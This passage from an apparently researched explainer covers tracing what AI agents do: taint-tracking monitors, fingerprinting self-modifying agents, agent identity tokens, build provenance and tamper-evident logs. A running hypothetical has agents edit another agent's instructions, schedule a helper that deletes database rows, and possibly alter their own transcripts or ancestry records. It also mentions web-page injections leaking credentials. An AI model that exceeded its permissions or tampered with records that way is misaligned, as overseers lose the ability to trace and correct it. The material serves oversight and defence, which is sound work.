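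In tests on data from two simulated attack exercises, fading labels cut false alarms more than tenfold and made the graphs 35 times smaller, without missing any significant attacker activity.

The assumption about timing holds for many ordinary programs but much less well for agents, because an instruction that an agent reads in the morning can still be in its context in the evening. A trust score is also less useful for attribution than for detecting attacks, since it measures how suspicious something is and doesn't identify a request. AgentLoupe lets users choose how long labels last before they expire, but any setting shorter than twelve hours could remove the link between B's work and the deleted rows.

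### How to measure AgentLoupe's errors

Nobody has measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a real one, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. Its two successful cases are weak evidence of its accuracy, because a tool that missed half of all such chains would still have a one in four chance of finding both.

Bao and colleagues call for experiments in which the real chains are known. A good version might go like this:

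1. Give agents several hundred varied tasks that involve writing programs, scheduling jobs and editing shared files. Some effects should come after a minute and others after a week, with restarts and other people's jobs in between.
2. Establish the real links without using AgentLoupe. Unique text in each input file would show which outputs copied from it, and an instruction-level replay could find inputs that a program had transformed. For an altered instruction file, the experimenters could repeat the later session many times with and without the new line.
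3. Include files that a process opens but doesn't use, to tempt the monitor into false links.
4. Compare AgentLoupe's links with the real ones.

The results should include both the share of reported links that are false and the share of real links that are missing. In the 50-file example, a monitor that reported all 2,500 links would miss no real links, but 98% of the links it reported would be false. The number of tasks matters too. If AgentLoupe found every chain in 300 independent tasks, the experimenters could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of chains like those in the test.

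Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) ran a similar test on a different tool, NeuroTaint, which they present in *Ghost in the Agent*. NeuroTaint works from an agent's logs and saves labels alongside the agent's stored memories, so a later session that retrieves a note also recovers its origin. When the agent does something sensitive, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint checks whether the note's wording or meaning appears in the tool call. If neither does, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without the note.

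Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios, half of them with a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. A comparison system, which mostly treated the existence of a path as evidence of a flow, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is about as good as guessing. This result is a reason for caution about AgentLoupe, which also reports paths.

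An experiment on AgentLoupe would need to decide whether a flow occurred from what the agent did in each run. Cai and colleagues instead labelled the flows according to how they had written each scenario. When they replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of labelled flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model often stopped before the sensitive action, so some of the missing flows probably never happened.

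## Recording the changes an agent makes to itself

In the NeuroTaint test, replacing the agent's model seems to have changed how often the agent went ahead with sensitive actions. An agent can keep the same name after such a change, just as A is still called "A" after C edits it, so each record needs to identify the version that was running.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, defines such agents as ones that update their own assets, architecture or model parameters and reuse the updates in later work. An agent that merely redrafts an answer doesn't qualify. For tracing, it helps to divide the agent more finely:

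| Part | Example of a change | What a version identifier must cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction files | C adds a line to A's file | The text of every file the harness loaded, in order |
| Long-term memory | A saves a note about a slow table | All the notes, and which of them went into each prompt |
| Saved skills and tools | B saves its script for reuse | The code, the libraries it uses and the description the model reads |
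| Harness code | An agent rewrites the rule for retrying failed commands | The code that ran, including edits nobody has committed, and the exact library versions |
| Model choice | An agent switches to a cheaper model | The model requested, the model the provider reports and the settings |
| Model weights | Someone trains the model on the agent's transcripts | The weight files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens |

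Changing a tool's description can change an agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites experiments in which longer or more positive descriptions made agents choose a tool more often.

The harness row requires exact versions because settings often allow a range. If the settings specify "version 2 or later" of a library, the harness might run 2.3 on Monday and 2.4 on Tuesday. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) therefore recommends recording both the requested configuration, which shows the intent, and the resolved one, which shows what ran.

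### A's fingerprint before and after C's edit

A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, works well as a version identifier because it changes if even one character of the file changes. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that logs every action, uses a standard hashing method called SHA-256. To identify a version of the whole agent, the harness can hash each part, list the results in a fixed order and hash the list. *VET Your Agent* (2025) similarly defines an agent's identity as the hash of a document that describes its configuration.

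For A, the result might look like this. The hashes are invented and shortened from 64 digits to four.

| Part of A | First day | Second day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction file | 3fa2 | **91d7** |
| Memory notes | 60be | 60be |
| Skills and tools | c815 | c815 |
| Harness code and libraries | 2d49 | 2d49 |
| Model name and settings | e07a | e07a |
| **Full configuration** | **7c1e** | **b094** |

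The list has to leave out anything that differs in every session, such as the start time, or no two sessions would match. The harness adds the full fingerprint to each of A's spans and stores the list and the files once. B and C have their own fingerprints. The span for C's edit also records the file's hash before the edit (3fa2) and after it (91d7).

On the second day, A runs the helper when someone asks for a sales report, and the company wants to know why. An investigator can work back as follows:

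1. A's spans from the second day have the fingerprint b094, while those from the first day have 7c1e.
2. The two lists differ only in the instruction file.
3. The saved copies of the file differ by one line, which tells A to use the helper for sales reports.
4. A search for the hash 91d7 finds span 11, C's edit.
5. The parents of span 11 lead through C's run to A's call that started C, and then to the user's original request.

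If no span had recorded writing version 91d7, the investigator would know that something outside the trace had edited the file, and could check the operating system's log. Similarly, if the "before" hash showed that C had started from a version that appears in no earlier record, the investigator would know that someone had already changed the file.

These steps show that C wrote the line and A loaded it, but not that A would have behaved differently without it. Hagar argues that attributing behaviour to one component requires a controlled comparison, and built TRACE to run such comparisons. It starts from a fixed configuration and changes one part at a time, such as a memory, a tool or the system prompt.

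In one experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections over 3,000 trials, with the same search results each time. A short text in memory stating a preference for a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A text expressing distrust of mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, but the increase varied substantially between models.

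The investigator could test C's line in the same way by repeating the second day's request with each version of the file. If A used the helper in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, that would be good evidence that the line caused the behaviour.

### Edits during a run

C edited the file while A's first session was still running. A had already loaded the old version, so 7c1e remained the right fingerprint for that session unless the harness reloaded the file. The harness should fingerprint the versions it loaded, because the files on disk may have changed since.

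This is harder with code. A running Python program keeps using the modules (files of code) it has already loaded, but it loads the new version of any module it first needs after an edit. If an agent edits a harness during a run, the harness could use a mixture of old and new code that never existed as a complete version. Restarting the harness after such an edit avoids this. For other changes during a run, the harness can record the old and new fingerprints, the time and the span that made the change, then add the new fingerprint to later spans.

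A hash can also cover everything the model reads. In *AgentDID* (2026), two parties to a conversation each hash the full context and compare the results to check that the agent hasn't lost part of it after a fault or a cache reset. This hash changes with every message, so it can't be used to group sessions that ran the same version of A. It works better when added to the record of each model call.

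### Hosted models that change without notice

A company that runs a model on its own machines can identify it by hashing the weights. If the model runs on a provider's machines, the company usually has only a name, and Hagar warns that the same name may not always refer to the same model. TRACE records both the name requested and the name reported. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) blocked each run until its software had checked the served model's name, tokenizer and context limit. Without this check, the experiment might have compared one model with itself under two names.

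If a provider changed the weights but kept the name, A's fingerprint would still be b094. The company could look for such changes by sending the same test prompts every day. Suppose the model chooses the safer of two commands 90% of the time. With 100 independent runs a day, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 percentage points, so most days should fall between 84% and 96%. A result of 70% would be a strong sign of a change, but 88% would not. The test can also miss changes that don't affect the model's responses to those prompts.

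Detecting that a model has changed doesn't restore the old version. *Pollard* (2026), a paper on controlling and replaying agents, treats reruns on hosted models as new experiments with random variation, not exact replays. The comparison of A's two instruction files is most convincing if the company runs it before the provider changes or withdraws the model.

### Memory and skills

Suppose A's notes grow too long and a model condenses them. One note records that the helper passed a test on a small copy of the database, and the model shortens this to "the helper is safe". A fingerprint would show that the notes had changed, but an investigator would also need to know what "safe" was based on.

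Wang and colleagues recommend saving this information whenever a system writes a memory:

- the type of source, the time and the agent that wrote it
- the evidence behind it
- the operation that produced it, such as summarising
- the confidence in it and its earlier versions

They also recommend separating raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. An investigator could then trace "safe" back to the test. If the test turned out to be faulty, the investigator could follow the same links forward to every note that relied on it and every session that retrieved one of those notes. All the memory systems they rated at least partly supported tracing writes and retrievals, but none fully supported handling contradictions or checking memories against evidence.

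*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the original events and summarises them with a fixed rule. In one example, a robot fails three times to pick up a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds 12 times with 25 newtons. The rule produces one fact that recommends 25 newtons, with a confidence of 0.83 and a link to the evidence. Anyone can check the fact by running the same version of the rule on the same events. A language model might write a different summary each time, so a harness that uses a model for this has to save both the original notes and the summary.

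Qin and colleagues leave this memory out of the hash that certifies the robot's identity, so that the robot doesn't need a new certificate whenever it learns something. In simulations, the hash stayed the same while the learned facts reduced wasted attempts by an average of 79.8%, compared with a control that estimated its confidence more simply. The robot's behaviour can therefore change a great deal under one identity, and an investigator would need a second hash, of the memory, to detect what the first one misses.

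Saved skills need similar links. If B saves its script as a skill and another agent adapts it for invoices, the new skill should link to the version it came from. Each run should record the hash of the skill it used. The company could then find every skill and run affected by a mistake in B's original, including runs by agents that had no contact with B.

### Agents built to rewrite themselves

Some researchers build agents whose main task is to improve their own code. An early example is the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built around a fixed language model and an archive that started with a single coding agent. The system repeated these steps 80 times:

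1. It chose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent studied the logs of its own test attempts and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent edited a copy of its code to create a child.
4. The child took a set of coding tests. It joined the archive if its code compiled and it could still edit code.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. A reader can trace this agent back through every parent using the archive and the saved code changes, prompts and settings. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a record of only the best agent at each step would have left gaps in its ancestry.

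The archive leaves out the children that failed the final step. A company would want to keep them, because a variant might do harm during its tests even if it never has children. The agents couldn't change the code that maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing this restriction in future work, but an agent could then alter the record of its own ancestry.

More recent systems have more complicated family trees. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent sometimes studies how an agent from another branch handled the same task, then adapts a useful behaviour to its own code without copying any files. The family tree attaches the resulting child only to the first agent's branch, so tracing the child's parents would miss the other agent's influence, and comparing the agents' code might miss it too.

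That influence can be large. The best agent solved 93.2% of 60 programming exercises, but when the system ran without this kind of borrowing, its best agent solved only 74.6%. A tracing system should therefore link each child to its parent and to every transcript its editor read. Liu and colleagues also warn that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in an agent's descendants, so an investigator who finds such an edit needs to check all of those descendants.

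*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that combines several changes at once. In each generation, ELITE usually creates seven children from the same parent, each with a different improvement. A language model inspects the children and writes one descendant that combines compatible ideas. In one run, the descendants incorporated the main idea from 25 of 41 eligible proposals. ELITE keeps a history of its editing instructions and the reasons for them, but those reasons are a model's account of what a change should do.

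After that run, the researchers tested the agents from the first generation that produced a descendant passing ELITE's automatic checks. Six of the children solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, one solved 3.3%, and the combined descendant solved 81.7%. Ren and colleagues point out that scores for whole agents don't show which mechanisms are worth keeping. They also don't show which mechanism caused a particular action.

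Finding out would require more tests. If a descendant combined five changes, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of them. Testing each combination once on 60 tasks would take 1,920 attempts, and repeats to allow for random variation would add more. Removing one change at a time would take only 300 attempts, but could miss changes that matter only in combination. Most companies would find it more practical to save every version and run such tests only after something goes wrong.

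### Agent libOS

These archives record how an agent changed, but they are less useful for tracing what a changed agent did outside its tests. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, a layer of software between an agent and the resources it uses. The agent can write new tools, load skills and start other agents, but a tool it writes can act only by sending requests to the runtime. The runtime saves the tool's source code and hash.

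When an agent asks to affect something outside the runtime's own database, such as a file or a web service, the runtime:

1. checks the agent's permissions and saves the intended action
2. checks the permissions again and sends the request
3. records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown
4. links the outcome to the model call, the tool call, the permission decision, any human approval and the resources used

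If the runtime crashes after sending a request, the outcome stays unknown unless the outside service can supply evidence, such as a receipt. The runtime doesn't treat the action as failed or blindly repeat it.

Each type of operation has a list of required records and links, and a completeness check looks for any that are missing. For each model call, the runtime also records which stored items it included, whether it shortened them, and which items it left out and why. This would help an investigator find out whether A saw the original note about the helper's test or only a shortened version.

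In 33 scripted tasks, all 119 effects were authorised and had matching audit records. Three simpler designs passed the safety checks on only 13 of the 33 tasks and had no matching audit records, but Zhang had deliberately left parts of the runtime out of them. The scripted tasks tested the runtime, not a model's judgement. In a separate test, a real model in a single configuration did four kinds of work, such as maintaining software and handling a refund, and all 12 runs met the requirements for both safety and usefulness.

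Zhang doesn't claim that the links explain why a model acted. They can show that a model call included C's line and requested the helper, but not that the line led to the request. A complete record also doesn't mean that the action was safe.

Agent libOS would record only part of the sales report. If B had permission to run shell commands, its Python script and the helper could both act outside the runtime's control, so the company would still need a monitor in the operating system.

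### Whether a changed agent is the same agent

For debugging, even a small change should count as a new version. An engineer who wants to reproduce the second day's behaviour needs b094, with the memory and model the agent used that day. The definition in *VET Your Agent* suits this purpose, because any change to the configuration document produces a new identity.

That definition would work badly for revoking access. If the company blocked b094, A could get a new fingerprint by saving one more memory note, and the block would no longer apply. The block has to apply to A's later versions and to any permissions A has passed on. It also has to stay in force if A returns to an earlier version. When Agent libOS restores an agent from a saved copy, it doesn't restore permissions revoked after the copy was made.

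Responsibility depends more on people and organisations than on how much of A's configuration has changed. The company that operated A on the first day still operated it on the second, and it remains responsible after C's edit. It may matter who gave C permission to edit the file and whether anyone reviewed the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes the operator and the authorising person or process in an agent's identity record, along with the agent instance, its tools and the limits of its authority.

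An agent's behaviour is a poor substitute for these records. *AI Identity* (2026) rules out identifying an agent by its behaviour, since the same prompt can lead to different actions. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes starting an agent many times and measuring how often it describes itself as expected. This could reveal an unstable agent, but it may not distinguish the two versions of A, which would probably give the same name and role.

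A practical record could give agent A a permanent name, a fingerprint for each version and an identifier for each running instance. The sessions on the two days would then share a name but have different fingerprints and instance identifiers. An engineer could search by fingerprint, and an administrator could block the name.

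## Tying actions and code to an accountable identity

The sales database doesn't receive A's name, fingerprint or instance identifier, so it can log the account the helper used but not the agent behind it. An investigator's job would be much easier if each request carried proof of who sent it and on whose behalf.

### What a service's log can distinguish

Most services identify a caller by its credential, such as a password or a token (a piece of data that grants access). Their logs therefore can't identify the caller more precisely than the credential does.

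| Credential | What the service can log | Whom the log can't tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shared key, which works like a password for software | The key's owner, often a company or project | A, B, C, the helper and any other program with the key |
| The user's own token | The user | The user and every agent working for them |
| A's credential, which its subagents also use | A | A, B and C |

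Agents often use shared keys and users' tokens because the usual alternative, OAuth 2.0, doesn't suit them. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give an application access to their data, for example by allowing a calendar app to read their flight bookings. It assumes that the person is present to consent and that access passes only once, from the person to one application. According to *AI Identity*, when OAuth is used unchanged for agents, they either reuse the user's token or rely on a broad, permanent key, and both destroy accountability.

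Subagents make actions harder to attribute. *PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts one subagent to book flights and another to file expenses. Both use the first agent's credentials, so someone investigating an incident can't tell which of them acted. Network addresses don't help much, since agents on the same machine usually share one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that an address may not reliably identify an agent instance.

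### Identifiers for agent instances

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's significant outputs, for example as a header in a web request. The identifier could link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the agent's goal and tools, whether a user or another agent started it, and the people and companies involved.

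A related paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), suggests an identifier in two parts, such as `reportagent-v3:7f3e` for B. All instances of the same system share the first part, and the second is unique to B. The ID would also link to the instance that started B and to any that B started. A saved session keeps its ID when a user reopens it, because the earlier conversation may explain its behaviour. If the user regenerates a reply and continues from there, the new branch gets its own ID with a link to the original.

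In one hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts subagents through several AI providers. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with its calls. After victims complain, the police can follow the links from these IDs to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that tracing network addresses might lead to the same person, but more slowly.

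The provider can link two instances only if it can tell that one came from the other. Chan and colleagues say in *Visibility into AI Agents* that there are no methods for determining when an agent has created a subagent. A user can also avoid a link by copying an old conversation into a new session. Both papers rely on analysis and imagined cases, so they don't show how often the links would work in practice.

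### Proof that a user delegated the work

Anyone can copy an identifier into a request, so a service needs a way to verify it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose doing this with an extension of OpenID Connect, a sign-in system built on OAuth. The user signs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The agent can then present three signed tokens:

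- **User ID token:** identifies the user, as in an ordinary login.
- **Agent ID token:** identifies the agent, and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **Delegation token:** states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it, and it can include hashes of the other two tokens.

A service that checks the signatures and hashes can verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user granted the permissions it is trying to use. If another agent substituted its own ID token, the hash would no longer match.

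For the sales report, the delegation token might let A read the sales table and edit the report's code until midnight. A database that checked such tokens could have refused the deletion because the token allowed only reading and had expired two hours earlier. But the database would have to require a token from every program that connects, because if it also accepted the reporting system's password, the helper could use that instead.

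### Credentials that expire in minutes

Engineers can also treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software with an identity of its own. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to do this with existing standards. Their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has co-authors from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The process works roughly like this:

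1. When an agent starts, an identity service checks evidence about it, such as the machine it runs on and the origin of its software.
2. If the evidence is good enough, the service issues a credential that ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key and has an expiry time.
3. The agent uses the key to prove its identity when it contacts other services.
4. The agent renews the credential before it expires, and the service can check the evidence again.

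Kasselman and colleagues call permanent API keys an "antipattern" because they don't convey identity, often last a long time and are hard to replace. They also say the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, since hidden instructions in a web page could cause it to reveal them.

Under their scheme, the access token identifies both the agent and the user it acts for. The audit record has to include both, along with the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and a request identifier. It should also show any risk assessment behind the decision and any later loss of access. They advise logging a hash or identifier of each token instead of the full token, which a thief might be able to use if they found it in a log.

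The helper can't rely on a short-lived credential from B. If that credential lasted ten minutes from 14:05, it would expire almost twelve hours before the helper runs. B could write a permanent password into the helper, but then the database would again log only a shared account. It would be better if the machine gave the helper its own identity at 02:00. The database could then log "sales-helper", although an investigator would still need other records to connect the helper to B.

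Subagents are also hard to identify individually. If agents A, B and C share one harness process, an identity service that checks processes may issue one credential for all three. At a November 2025 IETF meeting, one participant said that credentials need to distinguish instances of the same workload. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, points out that OAuth applications have to register in advance, which is impractical for agents that start on demand. SPIFFE, a widely used workload identity system, requires an administrator to set up identities. Sweeney finds that no standard covers how a new agent gets its first identity.

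### One delegation chain, token by token

OAuth token exchange can record delegation between agents. A program sends one token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and receives another for a particular purpose. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), includes an `act` claim, a field that identifies the current actor.

Suppose the user who wants a faster report is called Maria. The exchange could go like this:

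1. Maria approves A's access, and A receives a token with Maria as the subject and A as the actor.
2. A starts B and gives it this token.
3. B sends the token to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity, and asks to read the sales database.
4. The server checks both and issues a new token with B as the actor and A nested inside.

The main part of B's token would look like this:

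```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "scope": "sales:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-A"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies B as the current actor, and the inner one identifies A as an earlier actor. When the database decides whether to allow a request, it may consider only the top-level claims (Maria, the permission to read sales data and the intended database) and the current actor, B. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim like A's as "informational only". The database can log A's name but must not use it to allow or refuse access.

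If an administrator set the database to block A, B's token would therefore still work. The administrator would have to stop the authorization server from issuing tokens through A, and then revoke B's token or wait for it to expire.

The nested claims are useful evidence, but an investigator has to trust the server's version of the chain. Although the server can sign the whole token, the standard doesn't require A and B to sign their own steps. Some servers also add a layer when the same agent exchanges a token twice, so the number of layers isn't a reliable count of delegations.

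Prasad and colleagues point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking a chain. They propose six formats, which include options to disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. Another draft, *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), notes that an outside organisation often can't verify that each agent passed on no more authority than it had.

### Which standards are ready

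The IETF's workload identity group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working-group version had replaced it by September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the draft, not that the draft is a finished standard. When Kasselman and colleagues asked for adoption at the July IETF meeting, one participant objected that the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether an agent with only an identifier and a shared secret would count.

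The proposals by Rampalli, Sweeney, and Prasad and colleagues are at an earlier stage, as drafts submitted for discussion. McGuinness (2026) wrote another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, because the existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing ways for automated web clients to prove which company or product they belong to. That would help a website recognise a company's agents, but not necessarily distinguish B from C.

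In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including what information an agent's identity needs, whether the identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST's cybersecurity centre plans a demonstration project.

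A company can already replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials, give each subagent its own, and log the user and the agent separately. Depending on one draft's format for delegation chains would be riskier, since that format could easily change.

### Who wrote a line of code

The helper is also a file, and showing who wrote it takes different evidence. Developers usually keep code in Git, which saves each set of changes as a commit. A commit includes the author's name and email address, the time, and a hash that covers the files and the earlier history. The hash makes later alterations detectable, but Git takes the author's name from its settings without checking it. If B commits code from Maria's computer, the commit will probably list Maria as the author.

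Maria can sign her commits, but a signature proves only that someone or something used her key, and B may be able to use it too. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message crediting themselves as co-author, but anyone can add or delete it. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, not whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

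Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open format that, as Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* summarises it, records which AI wrote which lines in which conversation. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's other supporters. In April, Thoughtworks reported early interest and rated the format "Assess", so it is too early to assume that a repository will contain these records.

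The details usually come from the agent's software. For instance, Git AI relies on supported agents to report which lines they wrote, rather than guessing from the code's style. Another tool, agentdiff, signs a record of the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the line numbers. The signature can reveal later changes to the record, but it doesn't guarantee that the original report was correct.

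Line records can also become outdated. When a developer amends a commit or moves it elsewhere in the project's history, the commit gets a new hash. A record attached to the old hash no longer matches the commit, so *agent trace cli* updates its records after such changes.

A tool that records only the agent's own edits would credit B with the Python script but miss `helper.rs`, which the script generated.

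### From the running helper back to B's session

Build provenance connects a finished program to its source code through a signed statement of what went into the build, what came out and which system performed it. Two widely used standards work together, with in-toto providing a format for signed statements about software and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defining what a build statement should contain and how much protection it needs. At SLSA's stricter levels, the build's own steps can't access the signing key, so a malicious build script can't use it to sign a false statement.

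Suppose the company had required B to commit its code and use a central build service. An investigator could then trace the helper as follows, with invented and shortened hashes:

| From | To | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program running at 02:00 | Its file, with hash 5be2 | The operating system's log |
| File 5be2 | A build from commit 9c41 | The signed build statement |
| Commit 9c41 | The script and `helper.rs` | Git |
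| The script | B's session | The Agent Trace record |
| B's session | A's session and Maria's request | The saved parent identifiers |

None of these links depends on matching times. The link from the script to B's session is probably the weakest, because it relies on a report from B's software.

In the original example, however, B never committed the code or used a build service, so there is no Agent Trace record attached to a commit and no signed build statement. The investigator can still get the helper's hash from the operating system's log, but needs a record of the compilation to connect the helper to B.

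If B's transcript contains the Python script, the investigator can run it again and compile the resulting Rust code with the same compiler and settings. If the new program has hash 5be2, that is strong evidence that the investigator has found the right source code. A different hash is much weaker evidence that the code is wrong, because a build can include details such as file paths or the time.

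The company could also have B's harness sign a statement after each local build. But B may be able to sign a false statement if it can run commands on the machine that holds the signing key.

A stricter policy would let the scheduler run only programs with a valid build statement. The helper could not then have run until someone committed its source and sent it through the build service. The policy would also need to cover scripts, because otherwise B could schedule the Python interpreter, an approved program, to run an unapproved script. Applying the policy to every temporary script would slow agents down a lot, so it makes most sense for scheduled jobs and programs that can change important data.

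### Copied identifiers and agents without them

Chan and colleagues discuss three kinds of attack on agent identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems*. An attacker could change an ID on its way to a service, invent an ID and pretend that a trusted provider issued it, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against the first and digital signatures against the second. To prevent the third, the system has to tie the ID to the agent's output or request.

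In Kasselman and colleagues' approach, the agent signs with a private key that it never sends, so someone who copies a credential from a log can't use it without the key. But an attacker who tricks the agent into sending a request doesn't need the key, because the agent will sign the request itself. People can also lend their IDs or pass on what they obtained with one. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators never treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence.

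Another objection is that the people most likely to cause harm can avoid identifiers by downloading a model and running it without a provider that assigns IDs. A bank could require IDs for large transfers, and other services could limit how many requests a caller without an ID can make. Chan and colleagues suggest simple tools for obtaining IDs, so that people who run their own agents aren't excluded. They also recommend that services still admit agents without IDs during the trial period. An investigator therefore can't infer from a missing agent ID that a request came from a human.

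### Identifying an agent can expose its user

If Maria's assistant shops, books doctor's appointments and reads political news under one identifier, a record of its activity largely documents her life. Chan and colleagues compare this to how cookies track people across websites. Advertisers could target Maria through her assistant, thieves could steal the database linking the identifier to her account, and a government could force the provider to reveal her name.

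A service doesn't always need to know who Maria is. South and colleagues discuss credentials that let a user disclose only the facts relevant to a request, such as permission to make a purchase. The provider could keep the link to Maria's name and reveal it only for a justified investigation. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues similarly suggest giving each party only the detail and records it needs. They cite US derivatives regulators, who collect traders' identities only above a certain trading volume.

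Giving an agent a different identifier for each service would offer more protection, because the services couldn't easily combine their records. But it would make it harder to notice that one agent had harmed several services, which is one of the benefits that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* attributes to IDs. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to keep a private list of which identifiers belong to the same agent, although that list would need strong protection.

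The case for identifying agents is much stronger inside a company. The company needs to know which agent changed rows in its sales database, and the employee using the agent is on a work account. The same level of identification would be hard to justify for an agent that reads public web pages.

### What an identity leaves open

A valid token for B can show that the request used B's key and that the authorization server treated B as acting for Maria, but not whether B acted because of Maria's request, A's wording or a hidden instruction on a web page. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that auditors have to link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. Of these, tokens mainly cover delegation and authorization.

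These records can still help people decide who was at fault. If Maria allowed only reading, but the helper deleted rows through the reporting account, the company should ask how an agent got that account's password. If Maria's delegation did allow deletion, the company should ask whether she understood what she was approving. South and colleagues warn that people who get too many permission requests may approve them without reviewing them properly.

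*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which people or roles are accountable, so that accountability doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. The company could make the database's owner accountable for every account that can delete sales data. The owner would then have to answer for the missing rows, even if nobody could establish whether A, B or C caused the deletion.

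## Protecting the record and knowing what is missing

An investigator tracing the missing rows back to Maria's request needs records that someone may have altered or that the software may never have saved. If B has permission to edit its own transcript, for example, the investigator can trust the transcript only as much as they trust B.

A transcript that B can't edit still comes from a single source, the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep no such record, and the other three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it.

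Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether each record had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

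### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to run the logger as a separate process, under an account that the agent can't use, so that file permissions stop the agent from editing the log. In their own test setup, Dai and colleagues gave the loggers separate database accounts and confined each run to a network whose only exit was a proxy that forwarded the model requests and kept a copy. No outside connection bypassed the proxy in 84 runs. If an agent has administrator rights on its machine, the log should be kept on a different machine.

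It is safer still to send each entry immediately to storage where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. If someone takes over B's machine at 14:10, the entries sent at 14:05 are safe, but entries the machine sends afterwards may be false. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges that its system can protect the history from before a takeover but can't guarantee that anything recorded later is true.

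Entries are still unprotected between the event and their arrival in storage. Nitro, a logger that Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) built with eBPF, protects them by signing each one inside the kernel with a secret key and then replacing the key. Someone who later takes over the machine finds only the newest key, which can't produce valid signatures for earlier entries.

### A hash chain with four entries

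A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*),

where H is a hashing method such as SHA-256. Four entries from the sales report might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
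| 1 | 14:05:10, B runs `build_helper.py` | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:05:14, the linker writes `helper` | a41c | 7d20 |
| 3 | 14:12:30, C schedules `helper` for 02:00 | 7d20 | e93b |
| 4 | 14:13:05, C edits A's instruction file | e93b | 58f6 |

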